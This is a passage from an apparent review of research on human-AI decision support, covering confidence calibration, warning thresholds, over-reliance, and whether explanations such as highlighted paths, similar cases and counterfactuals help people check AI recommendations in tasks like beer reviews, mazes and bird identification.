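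Bad calibration does harm, though, and few users notice it. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with the help of an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average confidence was 60% (underconfident), 70% (calibrated) or 80% (overconfident). People followed wrong advice 28.2% of the time with the calibrated AI and 41.3% of the time with the overconfident one. The underconfident AI led people to reject more of its correct advice. The advice improved accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the AI was calibrated, 7.2 when it was overconfident and 6.5 when it was underconfident. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI realised that it was overconfident.

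In a second experiment, also with 126 people, the researchers told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback during practice. This time, 74% recognised the overconfidence, and people followed less of the AI's wrong advice. But they also lost trust in its predictions and rejected more of its correct advice, so they were no more accurate. It seems better to correct the confidence scores than to warn users about them.

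### Choosing a threshold

Where to put the threshold depends on how costly the different mistakes are. A warning system can miss an error, or it can raise a false alarm over a right answer. Let s be the calibrated confidence, M the cost of a missed error and F the cost of a false alarm. Without a warning, the expected cost is (1 − s)·M, the chance that the recommendation is wrong times the cost of missing the error. With a warning, it is s·F. The warning is worthwhile when

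s < M / (M + F)

If missing an error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the system should warn users whenever its confidence is below 90%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and a system that picks the more probable of two answers would never warn anyone, because that answer always has a probability of at least 50%.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same reasoning to analysts who sort computer-security alerts. It calculates the threshold from the costs of ignoring an attack and of investigating a harmless event, then adds a safety rule that escalates very uncertain alerts even if they fall slightly short of the threshold. People will often disagree about such costs. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on allocating donated kidneys, therefore fixed seven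 cost ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9, so that readers don't have to accept any single one.

A related formula, Chow's rule, covers systems that can withhold their answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for withholding, the system should withhold whenever its confidence is below 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need to distinguish 88% confidence from 96%, since it would answer either way. Calibration only has to be accurate around the threshold, unless the display also shows the confidence.

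A changed display makes people only somewhat more likely to catch an error, and somewhat more likely to reject good advice, whereas these formulas assume a warning always works. If the change raises the error recovery rate by G percentage points and lowers acceptance of right recommendations by L points, it improves accuracy when (1 − s)·G is greater than s·L, or when the model's confidence s is below G/(G + L). If all mistakes are equally serious, a display that gains 10 points of recovery and loses 2 points of acceptance is worth showing whenever confidence is below 83%. If it loses 5 points of acceptance, the threshold drops to 67%. Designers can learn G and L only by testing the display on people.

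### What to show below the threshold

Below the threshold, the system can argue for another answer, explain why it is unsure, withhold its recommendation, or make the low confidence more prominent. People don't always respond to a bare percentage. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) examined cases in which the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer. The model's confidence affected whether participants switched to its answer when they saw it as a calibrated frequency, in the style of "right in 8 cases out of 10". It had no detectable effect when they saw the raw probability, the calibrated probability or no confidence figure. The researchers analysed each condition separately, and these last three had only about 75 to 105 disagreements each, so the result is a reason to try frequencies but not proof that they work better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) also found that confidence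 was a poor predictor of whether people switched, in a question-answering task.

Even a calibrated number may mislead people if they don't take probabilities at face value. According to prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) adjusted calibrated scores to allow for this, and people made better decisions. But the system then displays a number that is not its best estimate, which may be hard to defend to a doctor or a judge. The paper also describes earlier work in which overstating the AI's confidence made people more accurate, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. Overstating confidence could have this effect whenever people are too reluctant to accept advice that is usually right.

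The only test of whether explaining a model's uncertainty helps more than just reporting it was discouraging. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or neither. The groups were equally confident in their decisions and did not differ significantly in how much they said they relied on the AI. People were slightly less confident when the AI's certainty was low, whether or not they saw an explanation. Self-reports can't show whether people rejected the recommendations that were wrong.

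### Inputs unlike the training data

Calibration assumes that future cases will resemble the held-out ones. Guo and colleagues state this assumption, but it often fails in real systems. If a developer calibrates a model on beer reviews and then uses it on reviews of lawyers, a displayed confidence of 90% means only that the model was right on about 90% of the beer reviews with that score. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) point out in *To Err Is AI!* that published test accuracy has the same weakness.

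Confidence can also be misleading because a model can be unreliable on a case for two different reasons. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) separates ambiguous inputs from novel ones. A beer review with as much praise as complaint is ambiguous. A model that has seen many such reviews, some labelled positive and some negative, will tend to give it a middling score. A novel input comes from a region with little or no training data. There, the score depends on how the model extends patterns from elsewhere, and it may well be 99%, in which case no confidence threshold will catch the input.

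Users may or may not notice by themselves when a case is unlike the model's training data. Models tend to be less accurate on these unfamiliar cases, so people have more chance to contribute. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, used two datasets on whether defendants would reoffend and one on guessing people's professions from short biographies. They created unfamiliar cases by, for example, training a model on older defendants and testing it on younger ones. For the defendants, people agreed with the AI less on unfamiliar cases, and in particular accepted fewer of its wrong predictions. Teams of a person and the AI sometimes did slightly better than the AI alone on those cases, but not on familiar ones. For the biographies, however, people agreed with the AI more on unfamiliar cases. *Human-AI Collaboration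 via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes an experiment by Chiang and Yin with the same worrying result: people relied more on the model for unfamiliar inputs even though it did worse on them.

A system therefore needs a separate check for novelty. A simple check measures how far each new case is from the nearest training examples and warns the user if the distance is greater than for, say, 99% of the held-out cases. Some of these warnings will be false alarms, because a model can be right about an unusual case. The warning should say that the model has seen few cases like this one, to give the user a reason to disregard a confidence figure such as "95%". Developers can also recalibrate the model using the true answers to recent cases, but only if those answers become available soon enough.

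### An early test with 1,626 people

The experiments with Marvin were an early test of explanations that depend on the model's confidence. Bansal and colleagues first ran a pilot in which 150 people judged beer reviews with help from a simple model. Some saw only the model's recommendation and confidence, while others also saw highlighted words that gave a one-sided or two-sided explanation. Neither explanation significantly changed overall accuracy. The one-sided version helped slightly when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong, while the two-sided version misled fewer people. This suggested using one-sided explanations when the model was confident and two-sided ones when it wasn't.

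The main experiments involved 1,626 participants and three tasks: 50 beer reviews, 50 book reviews and 20 LSAT questions. The researchers chose items so that the AI would be about as accurate as people working alone. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. After each item, participants learned whether they had answered correctly. For the reviews, they earned five cents per right answer and a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

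About 100 people took part in each condition. One group worked alone, and another saw the recommendation and its confidence. The remaining groups saw both of these plus one-sided, two-sided or adaptive explanations. For the reviews, the adaptive explanations were either automatic or hand-made. For the LSAT, no automatic method of the time produced reasonable explanations, so one of the researchers shortened a preparation book's explanations of the right answers and wrote arguments in the same style for the wrong ones. This was a hard test because the arguments for wrong answers were meant to sound as good as those for right answers.

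In every task, every group with AI help achieved complementary performance, which earlier studies had not found. But no explanation did significantly better than showing the AI's confidence alone. For the beer reviews, people scored 82% on their own, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when one-sided explanations were added. Scores were so consistent across about 100 people per group that the explanations are unlikely to have had an undetected benefit of much more than a percentage point on these reviews.

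One-sided explanations generally made people more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people who saw these explanations were less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT than people who saw only its confidence. On the book reviews, the explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect this is because most people could have avoided the AI's errors on books without help. After seeing it make obvious mistakes, participants may have stopped paying attention to it. In a sample of written comments, 30% of those who judged books reported mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 23% for beer and 11% for the LSAT.

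As intended, people agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low if they saw adaptive explanations rather than one-sided ones. But accuracy on each task was not significantly different from accuracy with confidence alone, and hand-made explanations did not do significantly better than automatic ones. Participants liked them, though. For beer reviews, 70% of those with hand-made adaptive explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence.

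Cohen and colleagues likewise found that people in their first puzzle experiment were no more accurate with explanations than with the AI's answer alone, although a model's written reasons did help on their LSAT questions.

### Working through the beer reviews

The threshold for the adaptive explanations was the model's median confidence, 89.2% for beer, so half the reviews got each kind of explanation. By the cost formula, a designer would only choose a threshold that high if a missed error were about eight times as costly as a false alarm. The AI's 8 errors in 50 reviews fell mostly in the low-confidence half:

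| Half of the reviews | AI right | AI wrong | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 18 | 7 | 72% |
| High confidence | 24 | 1 | 96% |

Confidence was therefore a good guide to where the errors were. Suppose people had ignored the AI on the 25 low-confidence reviews and accepted all its recommendations on the other 25. At their unaided accuracy of 82%, they would have got 20.5 of the low-confidence reviews right. Adding the AI's 24 right answers on the others gives 44.5 out of 50, or 89%, which is the accuracy people achieved when they saw only the confidence figure. An adaptive explanation could improve on this only by raising people's accuracy above 82% on the uncertain reviews or by helping them catch the one confident error.

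The calculation assumes that people are as accurate on the low-confidence reviews as on the rest. If people also find those reviews harder, the true figure is lower. For instance, if they got 75% of them right, the team would reach 85.5%. The figure could also be higher. In a pilot, before the researchers selected the final 50 reviews, people working alone scored 87%. At that rate, the team would reach 91.5%, 2.5 points better than the confidence display. The 82% is the better estimate because it comes from the main experiment, but the uncertainty is as large as any benefit the researchers were looking for.

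Some participants were already applying a rule like this. Ninety people in the sample of comments mentioned using the confidence figure, and 27% of those had a cut-off in mind, usually between 80% and 100%. One wrote, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it." People who can see the percentage can adapt their behavior to it, so an adaptive explanation can add less.

Bansal and colleagues offer two reasons why the lower agreement did not lead to higher accuracy. The first is that high-confidence errors remain hidden, because the adaptive rule adds no counter-argument to them. This is a serious flaw in the method, but it can't explain much of the result here. Only one beer review had such an error, and people could have missed it and still scored 98% by getting every other review right. One review is also far too few to show how people handle confident errors in general.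 These errors might matter more than all the others in medicine, where one confident mistake could be fatal.

The other reason is that doubting an answer is different from knowing the right one. This matters for the LSAT questions but not for the reviews, which have only two possible labels, so the difficulty there is knowing which recommendations to reject. Of the 25 uncertain recommendations, 18 were right. If a display lowered agreement by 10 percentage points on all of them equally, people would lose 1.8 right answers and gain only 0.7, which would lower their overall score by 2.2 points. A display raises the score only if the share of wrong recommendations that people newly reject is more than 2.6 times the share of right ones that they newly reject. A fall in agreement on low-confidence cases is therefore not a sign of success in itself.

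### Signals other than confidence

Bansal and colleagues propose several ways to go beyond using the model's confidence. An AI could play devil's advocate and present doubts even when it agrees with the user. This would cover high-confidence errors, but it would also raise doubts about many right answers. In the high-confidence half of the beer reviews, there were 24 right recommendations for each wrong one. If the counter-arguments made people reject 2% more of the right ones, they would have to raise the recovery rate by more than 48 percentage points to make up for it. A gentler version gives a short summary of the evidence for each likely answer and lets users ask for more. Users could ignore the extra material when they don't need it, but they would have to suspect an error before they looked.

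The system could also adjust its explanations according to how often the user agrees with the AI. If a person who is right 82% of the time and an AI that is right 84% of the time make independent mistakes on a two-option task, they should give the same answer about 72% of the time. A user who agrees with the AI on 95% of cases is probably just following it, and the system could respond by showing more counter-arguments. This identifies users who need to be more careful, but not which recommendations are wrong. The researchers also suggest showing the AI's answer only after the user has given one, or having the AI present evidence for every option without recommending any.

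Better measures of uncertainty might catch some confident errors directly. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) ran a medical model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and measured how much its output varied. Some predictions that the model made with high confidence turned out to be unstable and badly wrong. With the new measure added, a randomly chosen error ranked as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right answer 77% of the time, up from 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The improvement is small, so many confident errors would still get through. The users in this work were AI agents, and they used the measure best when it was a yes-or-no flag rather than a raw number.

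Disagreement between parts of a system is another possible warning. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, published in November 2026, tested this with 240 people who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. They judged whether an advertised price was reasonable or too high. A language model, GPT-5.1, had assessed each car from its photographs alone, from its specifications alone, and from both together. All participants saw the combined recommendation, and half also saw the two separate assessments.

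| Separate assessments | Accepted right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agree, hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agree, shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagree, hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagree, shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

When the assessments agreed, showing them made people accept more advice, both correct and incorrect. People did not get better at telling the two apart; d′, calculated from these percentages, was already close to zero and went from 0.23 to 0.17. Accuracy on those cars still rose by 3.8 percentage points because most of the advice was right. When the assessments disagreed, showing them had practically no effect.

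The researchers had chosen the cars so that the combined recommendation was right on exactly 75% of them both when the separate assessments agreed and when they disagreed. Neither agreement nor disagreement therefore carried any information about correctness. The experiment shows that a display of agreement can persuade people even when they have no good reason to find it reassuring. It does not show that people would overlook a useful warning, because those who ignored disagreement were right to do so. Participants also got no feedback, so they couldn't have learned whether either signal was informative. In a real system, disagreement might well predict errors, and people who had seen it do so might react differently.

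Only eight cars in each group had wrong recommendations, so a few unusual ones could have affected the override rates. The assessment from photographs was also skewed towards rating prices as reasonable, which may have made its disagreements less meaningful. Both assessments came from the same model, so even in a real system their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

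The researchers suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict. That would avoid the misleading reassurance, but it would have gained nothing else in their experiment on judging car prices, because people did not react to conflict. They had to guess what a disagreement meant. A developer should first check on held-out cases whether disagreement predicts errors. If recommendations were right 85% of the time when the assessments agreed and 60% when they disagreed, the system could display lower confidence in the second case, or give users both figures.

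## Choosing explanations that users can check

When a system warns that its recommendation may be wrong, the user still has to find out whether it is. If checking the recommendation with the help of the explanation takes as much time and effort as doing the task itself, the explanation saves the user nothing, and they may as well ignore it or accept the recommendation without checking it.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to account for the many experiments in which explanations failed to reduce over-reliance. Other researchers had blamed mental shortcuts or misplaced trust. The paper argues that people decide, perhaps without noticing, how much effort a recommendation deserves. For example, few people would send a suggested automatic reply to an important email from their boss without reading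 it, because a mistake would be embarrassing and reading the reply takes seconds.

### Accepting, checking or working alone

A user can accept a recommendation unchecked, check it, or ignore it and do the task alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this choice in words, but a simple formula makes the consequences easier to see. Let V be the value of a right answer to the user, W the effort of working alone and C the checking cost, all in the same units. Let s be the chance that the recommendation is right, and h the chance that the user would get the answer right alone. Suppose that a check always reveals an error, and that a user who finds one then does the task alone. The expected payoffs are

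Accept: sV

Work alone: hV − W

Check: sV + (1 − s)(hV − W) − C

Checking is therefore better than accepting when

C < (1 − s)(hV − W)

Checking an answer is worthwhile only if the effort it takes is less than the chance of an error multiplied by the gain from redoing the task. In the invented examples below, a right answer is worth 100 points and the AI is right 80% of the time.

| Task and explanation | Accept | Check | Work alone |
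|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task (h = 100%, W = 4, C = 3) | 80 | 96.2 | 96 |
| Hard task, slow explanation (h = 90%, W = 30, C = 25) | 80 | 67 | 60 |
| Hard task, quick explanation (h = 90%, W = 30, C = 5) | 80 | 87 | 60 |

On the easy task, the explanation hardly matters, because users do about as well by working alone and will catch the AI's errors either way. On the hard task, users do best by accepting every AI answer unless the explanation is quick to check. Checking the slow explanation takes 25 points of effort, less than the 30 needed to work alone, but it still isn't worthwhile. Because the AI is wrong in only one case out of five, a check is worth at most 12 points of effort.

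That limit falls as models improve. If the AI were right 98% of the time, a check would have to take less than 1.2 points' worth of effort. Users could reasonably use confidence figures to save their effort for cases where the model is less sure. If its confidence on one case is only 60%, a check is worth up to 24 points. Higher stakes also justify more effort. Without an explanation, working alone on the hard task becomes better than accepting the AI's answer once a right answer is worth more than 300 points.

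Users won't know these quantities exactly, so the model is better at predicting the direction of a change than its size.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory on 731 people recruited online. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also highlighted a path to that exit, which went through a wall when the recommendation was wrong. Participants practised with feedback and then solved 30 mazes without it, six of them with wrong recommendations. Those given the largest mazes solved half as many.

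The table shows how much more people over-relied in the first condition of each pair than in the second. The paper doesn't state the scale, but it is probably log-odds, in which case a difference of 1.74 means that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were nearly six times as high.

| Comparison | Mazes | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or easy maze, no explanation | – | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
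| No explanation or highlights | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| No explanation or highlights | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| No explanation or highlights | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Written directions or highlights | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Written directions or highlights | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

In the first experiment, with 340 people, over-reliance rose with the difficulty of the maze. Highlights reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in those of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25, although the researchers had expected a benefit at 25 by 25 too. In the 50 by 50 mazes, highlights also made people more accurate overall, so people hadn't just become more suspicious.

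The second experiment added 170 people who saw the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"). The list contained the same information as the highlights but took more work to follow, and people over-relied on the AI more than they did with the highlights. They did no better than people who saw only the recommendation.

A third, exploratory experiment added 31 people and two displays that made errors on the hard mazes more obvious. In one, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall. In the other, it continued in blue beyond the wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people will use a warning if it is obvious enough. But most systems have no test for their own mistakes, and software that can turn the path blue at a wall has already found the error, so it could withhold the recommendation instead.

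In the fourth experiment, 114 people earned a bonus of 1 cent for each right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They over-relied less when the bonus was larger. Highlights again reduced over-reliance, by 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36).

The last experiment measured how much 76 people valued explanations. They repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the recommendation and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation, while the software adjusted the price. People gave up about 17 more credits for highlights on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions. Yet highlights had not clearly reduced over-reliance on medium mazes in the first experiment. People may have been paying to save effort, so their willingness to pay doesn't show that they caught more errors.

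### How far the maze results carry over

The mazes were an ideal case for explanations because every right answer came with a legal path and every wrong answer with an illegal one. Anyone who checked the path had therefore checked the answer. Highlighted words in a review or regions of a photograph don't show in this way whether an answer is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose perfect explanations so that explanation quality would not affect the results, and they acknowledge that real systems rarely provide them. The task also had low stakes, and some participants enjoyed it.

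In earlier studies with a more ordinary task, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people questions about one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They saw no large effect and stopped well short of the planned number of participants. In one of these studies, at least 17 of the 57 people who had the longer text and no highlights mentioned skimming, scanning or searching it. If finding the answer was already that easy, highlights could save little effort. This explanation fits the theory, but the researchers only offered it after seeing the result.

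In pilot studies, small changes such as adding a progress bar, naming the AI or stating its accuracy also affected the results. The maze experiments are therefore good evidence that over-reliance depends on effort and reward, but a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a hospital or a bank.

### When users can verify an answer

Fok and Weld go further, arguing that explanations can produce complementary performance only to the extent that they let people verify the recommendation, and that most don't. They compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. Sudoku is an everyday example.

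Verification can be partial. Fok and Weld expect that highlighting 90% of a path through a maze would still help, because the user would have little left to do. An explanation can also confirm an answer without being able to refute it. A legal path proves that an exit is reachable, but if the path shown is illegal, there may still be another way through. A user who notices that the AI's reason is wrong may therefore reject a correct answer, and even a user who avoids this mistake has to solve the problem from scratch.

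For many decisions, nobody can verify the answer at the time. Whether a defendant will reoffend, for example, depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, so showing someone the defendant's record can't settle the question. An explanation can at most help them estimate the probability.

Fok and Weld support their claim with a table of 29 combinations of task and explanation from earlier studies. They credit explanations with complementary performance (the team beating both the person and the AI) in only five: trivia questions, Wikipedia questions, mazes and two question-answering tasks in which people could interact with the AI. In three more, including Marvin's reviews and the LSAT questions that went with them, the team beat both, but it also did so without explanations, when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

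Alufaisan and Marusich gave people an AI's predictions about others' incomes and about reoffending, with or without an explanation of which features had mattered. Explanations had no clear effect, and the strongest predictor of people's accuracy was the AI's accuracy. This result fits the theory well, but it also fits almost any other theory of why explanations fail, including the theory that people ignore them.

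Fok and Weld's argument may also be circular, because they decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known, and they treat verification as a matter of degree. A critic could say they would have found some verification in any explanation that worked. It would be fairer to first rate how much effort each explanation takes to check and then run the experiment, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did with their mazes.

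### Similar cases and the user's own knowledge

An experiment that showed people similar cases is harder to reconcile with the theory. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud as they used an AI. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed people's professions from short biographies. Each person answered 16 questions alone, then answered them again with the AI's recommendation and one of two explanations. For eight questions, they saw how much each feature had contributed to the recommendation. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

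The researchers picked questions so that the AI was right on ten and wrong on six. Adding up the decisions that they report for both tasks gives these figures:

| Condition | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.4% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Feature weights | 87.7% | 20.5% | 62.5% |
| Similar cases | 87.7% | 43.6% | 71.2% |

People benefited equally from the AI's right answers whether they saw feature weights or similar cases. But when the AI was wrong, those who saw feature weights gave up many of the right answers they had reached alone, while those who saw similar cases gave up few. People who saw feature weights ended up exactly as accurate as the AI, which was right 62.5% of the time.

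Users can't verify the AI's answer about one person from the true incomes or professions of two similar people. Copying the most similar person's true answer would have been right for only 63% of incomes and 60% of professions. The similar cases seem to have helped instead by showing where the model was unreliable. For 23 of the 78 wrong recommendations, the AI had also been wrong about both similar cases. People reached the right answer in 20 of those 23, but in only 14 of the other 55. For the 130 right recommendations, the AI had never been wrong about both similar cases.

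Two nearby mistakes were therefore a perfect warning sign in this small sample, and a very easy one to read. The sign probably wouldn't be perfect in general, but a developer could test it on held-out data and, if it worked there, use it to lower the displayed confidence automatically. Fok and Weld accept that explanations sometimes reveal serious flaws in a model. This experiment suggests that such signs of unreliability deserve as much attention as proof that an answer is right.

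The comparison has weaknesses. No condition showed the recommendation without an explanation, so the difference may have arisen because feature weights did harm, not because similar cases helped. Among the questions with wrong recommendations, those shown with similar cases were also easier for participants. Working alone, they had answered 48.7% of these correctly, compared with 39.7% of those they later saw with feature weights. Most participants had a graduate degree and experience with machine learning, and thinking aloud probably made them more careful than usual.

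The recordings help explain the numbers. Chen and colleagues found that people drew on three kinds of intuition to override the AI: a feeling about the answer, beliefs about which features mattered, and ideas about where AI tends to fail. One participant ignored a prediction about a truck driver because they knew some drivers earn a lot. Another complained that the coloured words led them to "scan the pink, scan the blue" and read less of the biography. In ten cases, people with highlighted biographies switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. In four of these, they followed the AI even though they had disagreed with the explanation.

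How hard an explanation is to check depends on what the user already knows. A feature weight helps only users who can tell when it is too high. Similar cases can teach users a little of what they don't know. For example, one participant worked out that an art teacher was really a professor because the biography mentioned the same sort of "sophisticated" venues as two professors' biographies did.

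Similar cases don't always help. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which similar cases did worse than feature weights. They also help only if the user can see the differences that matter. Photographs of western gulls, for example, are little help to someone who can't tell them from California gulls. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), people checked an AI's identification of birds. With a classifier that compares each photograph to its nearest neighbours, 21 users failed to reject the label "western gull" for California gulls.

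### The same reasons as text, chart or colour

Changing the form of an explanation can make it more persuasive without making it easier to check. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants answered, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Some saw no explanation, while others saw feature weights as coloured highlights in the table of data, as a bar chart or as text.

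Participants who saw highlights spent 1.9 times as long on their final decision as those who had no explanation. The ratio was 3.2 for the chart and 4.0 for the text. The chart and the text also made participants more likely to switch to the AI's answer. But the text persuaded people without AI experience almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. They switched in 76.7% of the cases where the AI was right and they had been wrong, and in 73.3% of the cases where the AI was wrong and they had been right. For people with AI experience, the rates were 51.1% and 36.9%, so they were somewhat better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

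These findings were exploratory, and the comparison between forms wasn't entirely fair because the highlights came from an earlier round with a simulated AI, while the chart and the text came from a later round with a real model. Still, the results suggest that reading time is not a reliable measure of checking. People spent longer on the text, but those without AI experience hardly used it to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

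In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's recommendation and its explanation. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants failed to follow it. In all of those cases, the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Across the experiment, participants took about half as long when the AI agreed with them. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it means that an explanation is least likely to get attention when the person and the AI have made the same mistake.

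### Counterfactuals and intervals

Counterfactuals usually describe a single change that would have altered the recommendation. For example, a model might have valued a house at €50,000 less if its living area had been 95 square metres instead of 110. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 90 to 98 square metres, which reveals more about how the model behaves.

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared intervals with single counterfactuals in an experiment in which 236 people estimated the prices of Dutch houses with an AI's help. Other groups saw feature weights or no explanation. In the first 20 trials, people with intervals made smaller errors than people with no explanation, by about 0.16 standard deviations on a transformed scale. Single counterfactuals and feature weights had no significant benefit. However, the three kinds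 of explanation didn't differ significantly, so the paper's claim that intervals are superior goes beyond its evidence.

The intervals did not seem to teach people how the model worked, either. In the next 20 trials, people had to predict both the price and the AI's estimate without help, and no group did better than another. In the final part, they chose whether to estimate each price themselves or leave it to the AI. People who had seen intervals chose the AI more often than those who had seen no explanation, but not when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house.

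People generally made larger errors when they relied on their own judgment, so choosing the AI more often may have been wise. But the experiment didn't vary the model's accuracy, so it can't show whether intervals helped people reject the AI's bad estimates or just made them more willing to use it. Counterfactuals have the same limitation as feature weights. They show what the model responds to, but users need to know something about house prices to judge whether that response is sensible.

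### Evidence for more than one answer

To check that an answer is the best of several, a user needs evidence about the alternatives too. Fok and Weld illustrate this with another maze, where the task is to find the nearest of three exits. If the AI draws only a path to its recommended exit, the user still has to measure the distance to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to every exit would produce complementary performance, but that drawing only the recommended path would not.

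Two-sided reasons similarly make arguments easier to check. They take longer to read than one-sided reasons, but they can save the user from having to think up the alternative, which is harder. This may be part of why students did so well on the LSAT questions when a model discussed all four choices.

The user then depends on the model to make a good case for the answers it has rejected. In the three-exit maze, a needlessly long path to one exit would make that exit look worse than it is, and the user could discover this only by solving that part of the maze. A weak argument for the second-best answer could mislead people in the same way. Designers should check that the reasons given for the alternatives are as strong as they can be, especially when one of the alternatives is right.

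### When the answer and the explanation don't match

An AI's explanation can be right or wrong whether or not its answer is right. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) tested all four combinations on 136 people with some interest in birds or nature. Participants identified 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI that was right about six of them. The AI's explanation was either a sentence about the bird's appearance or the three most similar photographs from its training data. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) analyses the experiment more fully.

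The researchers called a sentence incorrect if it misdescribed the recommended species, for example by giving a cerulean warbler a grey head. They called a set of three photographs incorrect if at least two showed another species. A "correct" explanation therefore matched the recommended species, even if the recommendation was wrong.

Non-experts could identify only 6% to 8% of the birds alone, so they had little knowledge to check the AI with. When the AI explained its answer in a sentence, their accuracy was 48.8% with correct sentences and 42.9% with incorrect ones. When it used photographs, their accuracy was 49.3% with correct photographs and 36.7% with incorrect ones. Incorrect photographs therefore lowered accuracy more than twice as much as incorrect sentences, mainly by making people less likely to take good advice. They switched to the AI's right answer 26 percentage points less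 often when the photographs didn't match it, and 3 points less often when the sentence didn't.

Experts had a different problem. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer only 29% of the time if the photographs correctly showed the species the AI recommended, compared with 57% if the photographs were incorrect. Three photographs of the same species evidently made a wrong answer look convincing. An accurate explanation of a wrong recommendation can therefore do more harm than a muddled one, which gives an expert a reason to doubt the AI.

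It is reasonable for users to react to photographs that don't match, because in a real system a mismatch might well be a sign of an error, as wrong predictions about similar cases were in Chen and colleagues' study. But the bird researchers prepared equal numbers of examples of each combination, so a mismatch didn't help people judge the answer, just as disagreement didn't in the car-price experiment.

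Experts working with the AI were more accurate than either experts or the AI alone, scoring 56.9% when the explanations were sentences and 55.4% when they were photographs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers selected test photographs so that the AI would be right only 50% of the time. It had been right on 86% of the photographs they chose from. Changing the explanation's tone from "might be" to "definitely" had no significant effect on reliance, so careful wording alone seems unlikely to protect people from a bad explanation.

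A wrong explanation may also harm people's later performance. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people classified architectural styles using written explanations. Incorrect explanations made people less accurate during the task and worse at doing it alone afterwards. For trainees who use an AI to learn a skill, the lasting effect could be more serious than a few wrong decisions.

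### Checking cost in medicine

Any check is harder to do under time pressure. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians said they had no time for feature weights on individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. That evidence helps users decide whether to use a tool, but it can't show which individual recommendations are wrong.

Fok and Weld list an experiment on sepsis treatment among those in which feature weights did not lead to complementary performance. They also cite it among several studies in which explanations made people more confident in their decisions or made the AI seem more useful, but neither effect means that patients got better treatment.

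How easily a doctor can check a recommendation depends on the kind of answer as well as the specialty. If an AI draws a box around a nodule, a radiologist can look inside the box, but checking a report of no nodule means reading the whole scan. A system could therefore be easy to check for false alarms and very hard to check for missed tumours, which are usually more dangerous. A doctor couldn't verify a forecast, such as whether a patient will return to hospital within a month, even with unlimited time.

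### A procedure for choosing a form

These findings suggest the following steps for a designer:

1. Ask whether anyone could verify the answer before the decision is due. For a forecast, nobody can, so show calibrated confidence. Add similar past cases if tests on held-out data show that the model's mistakes on them predict its mistakes on new ones.
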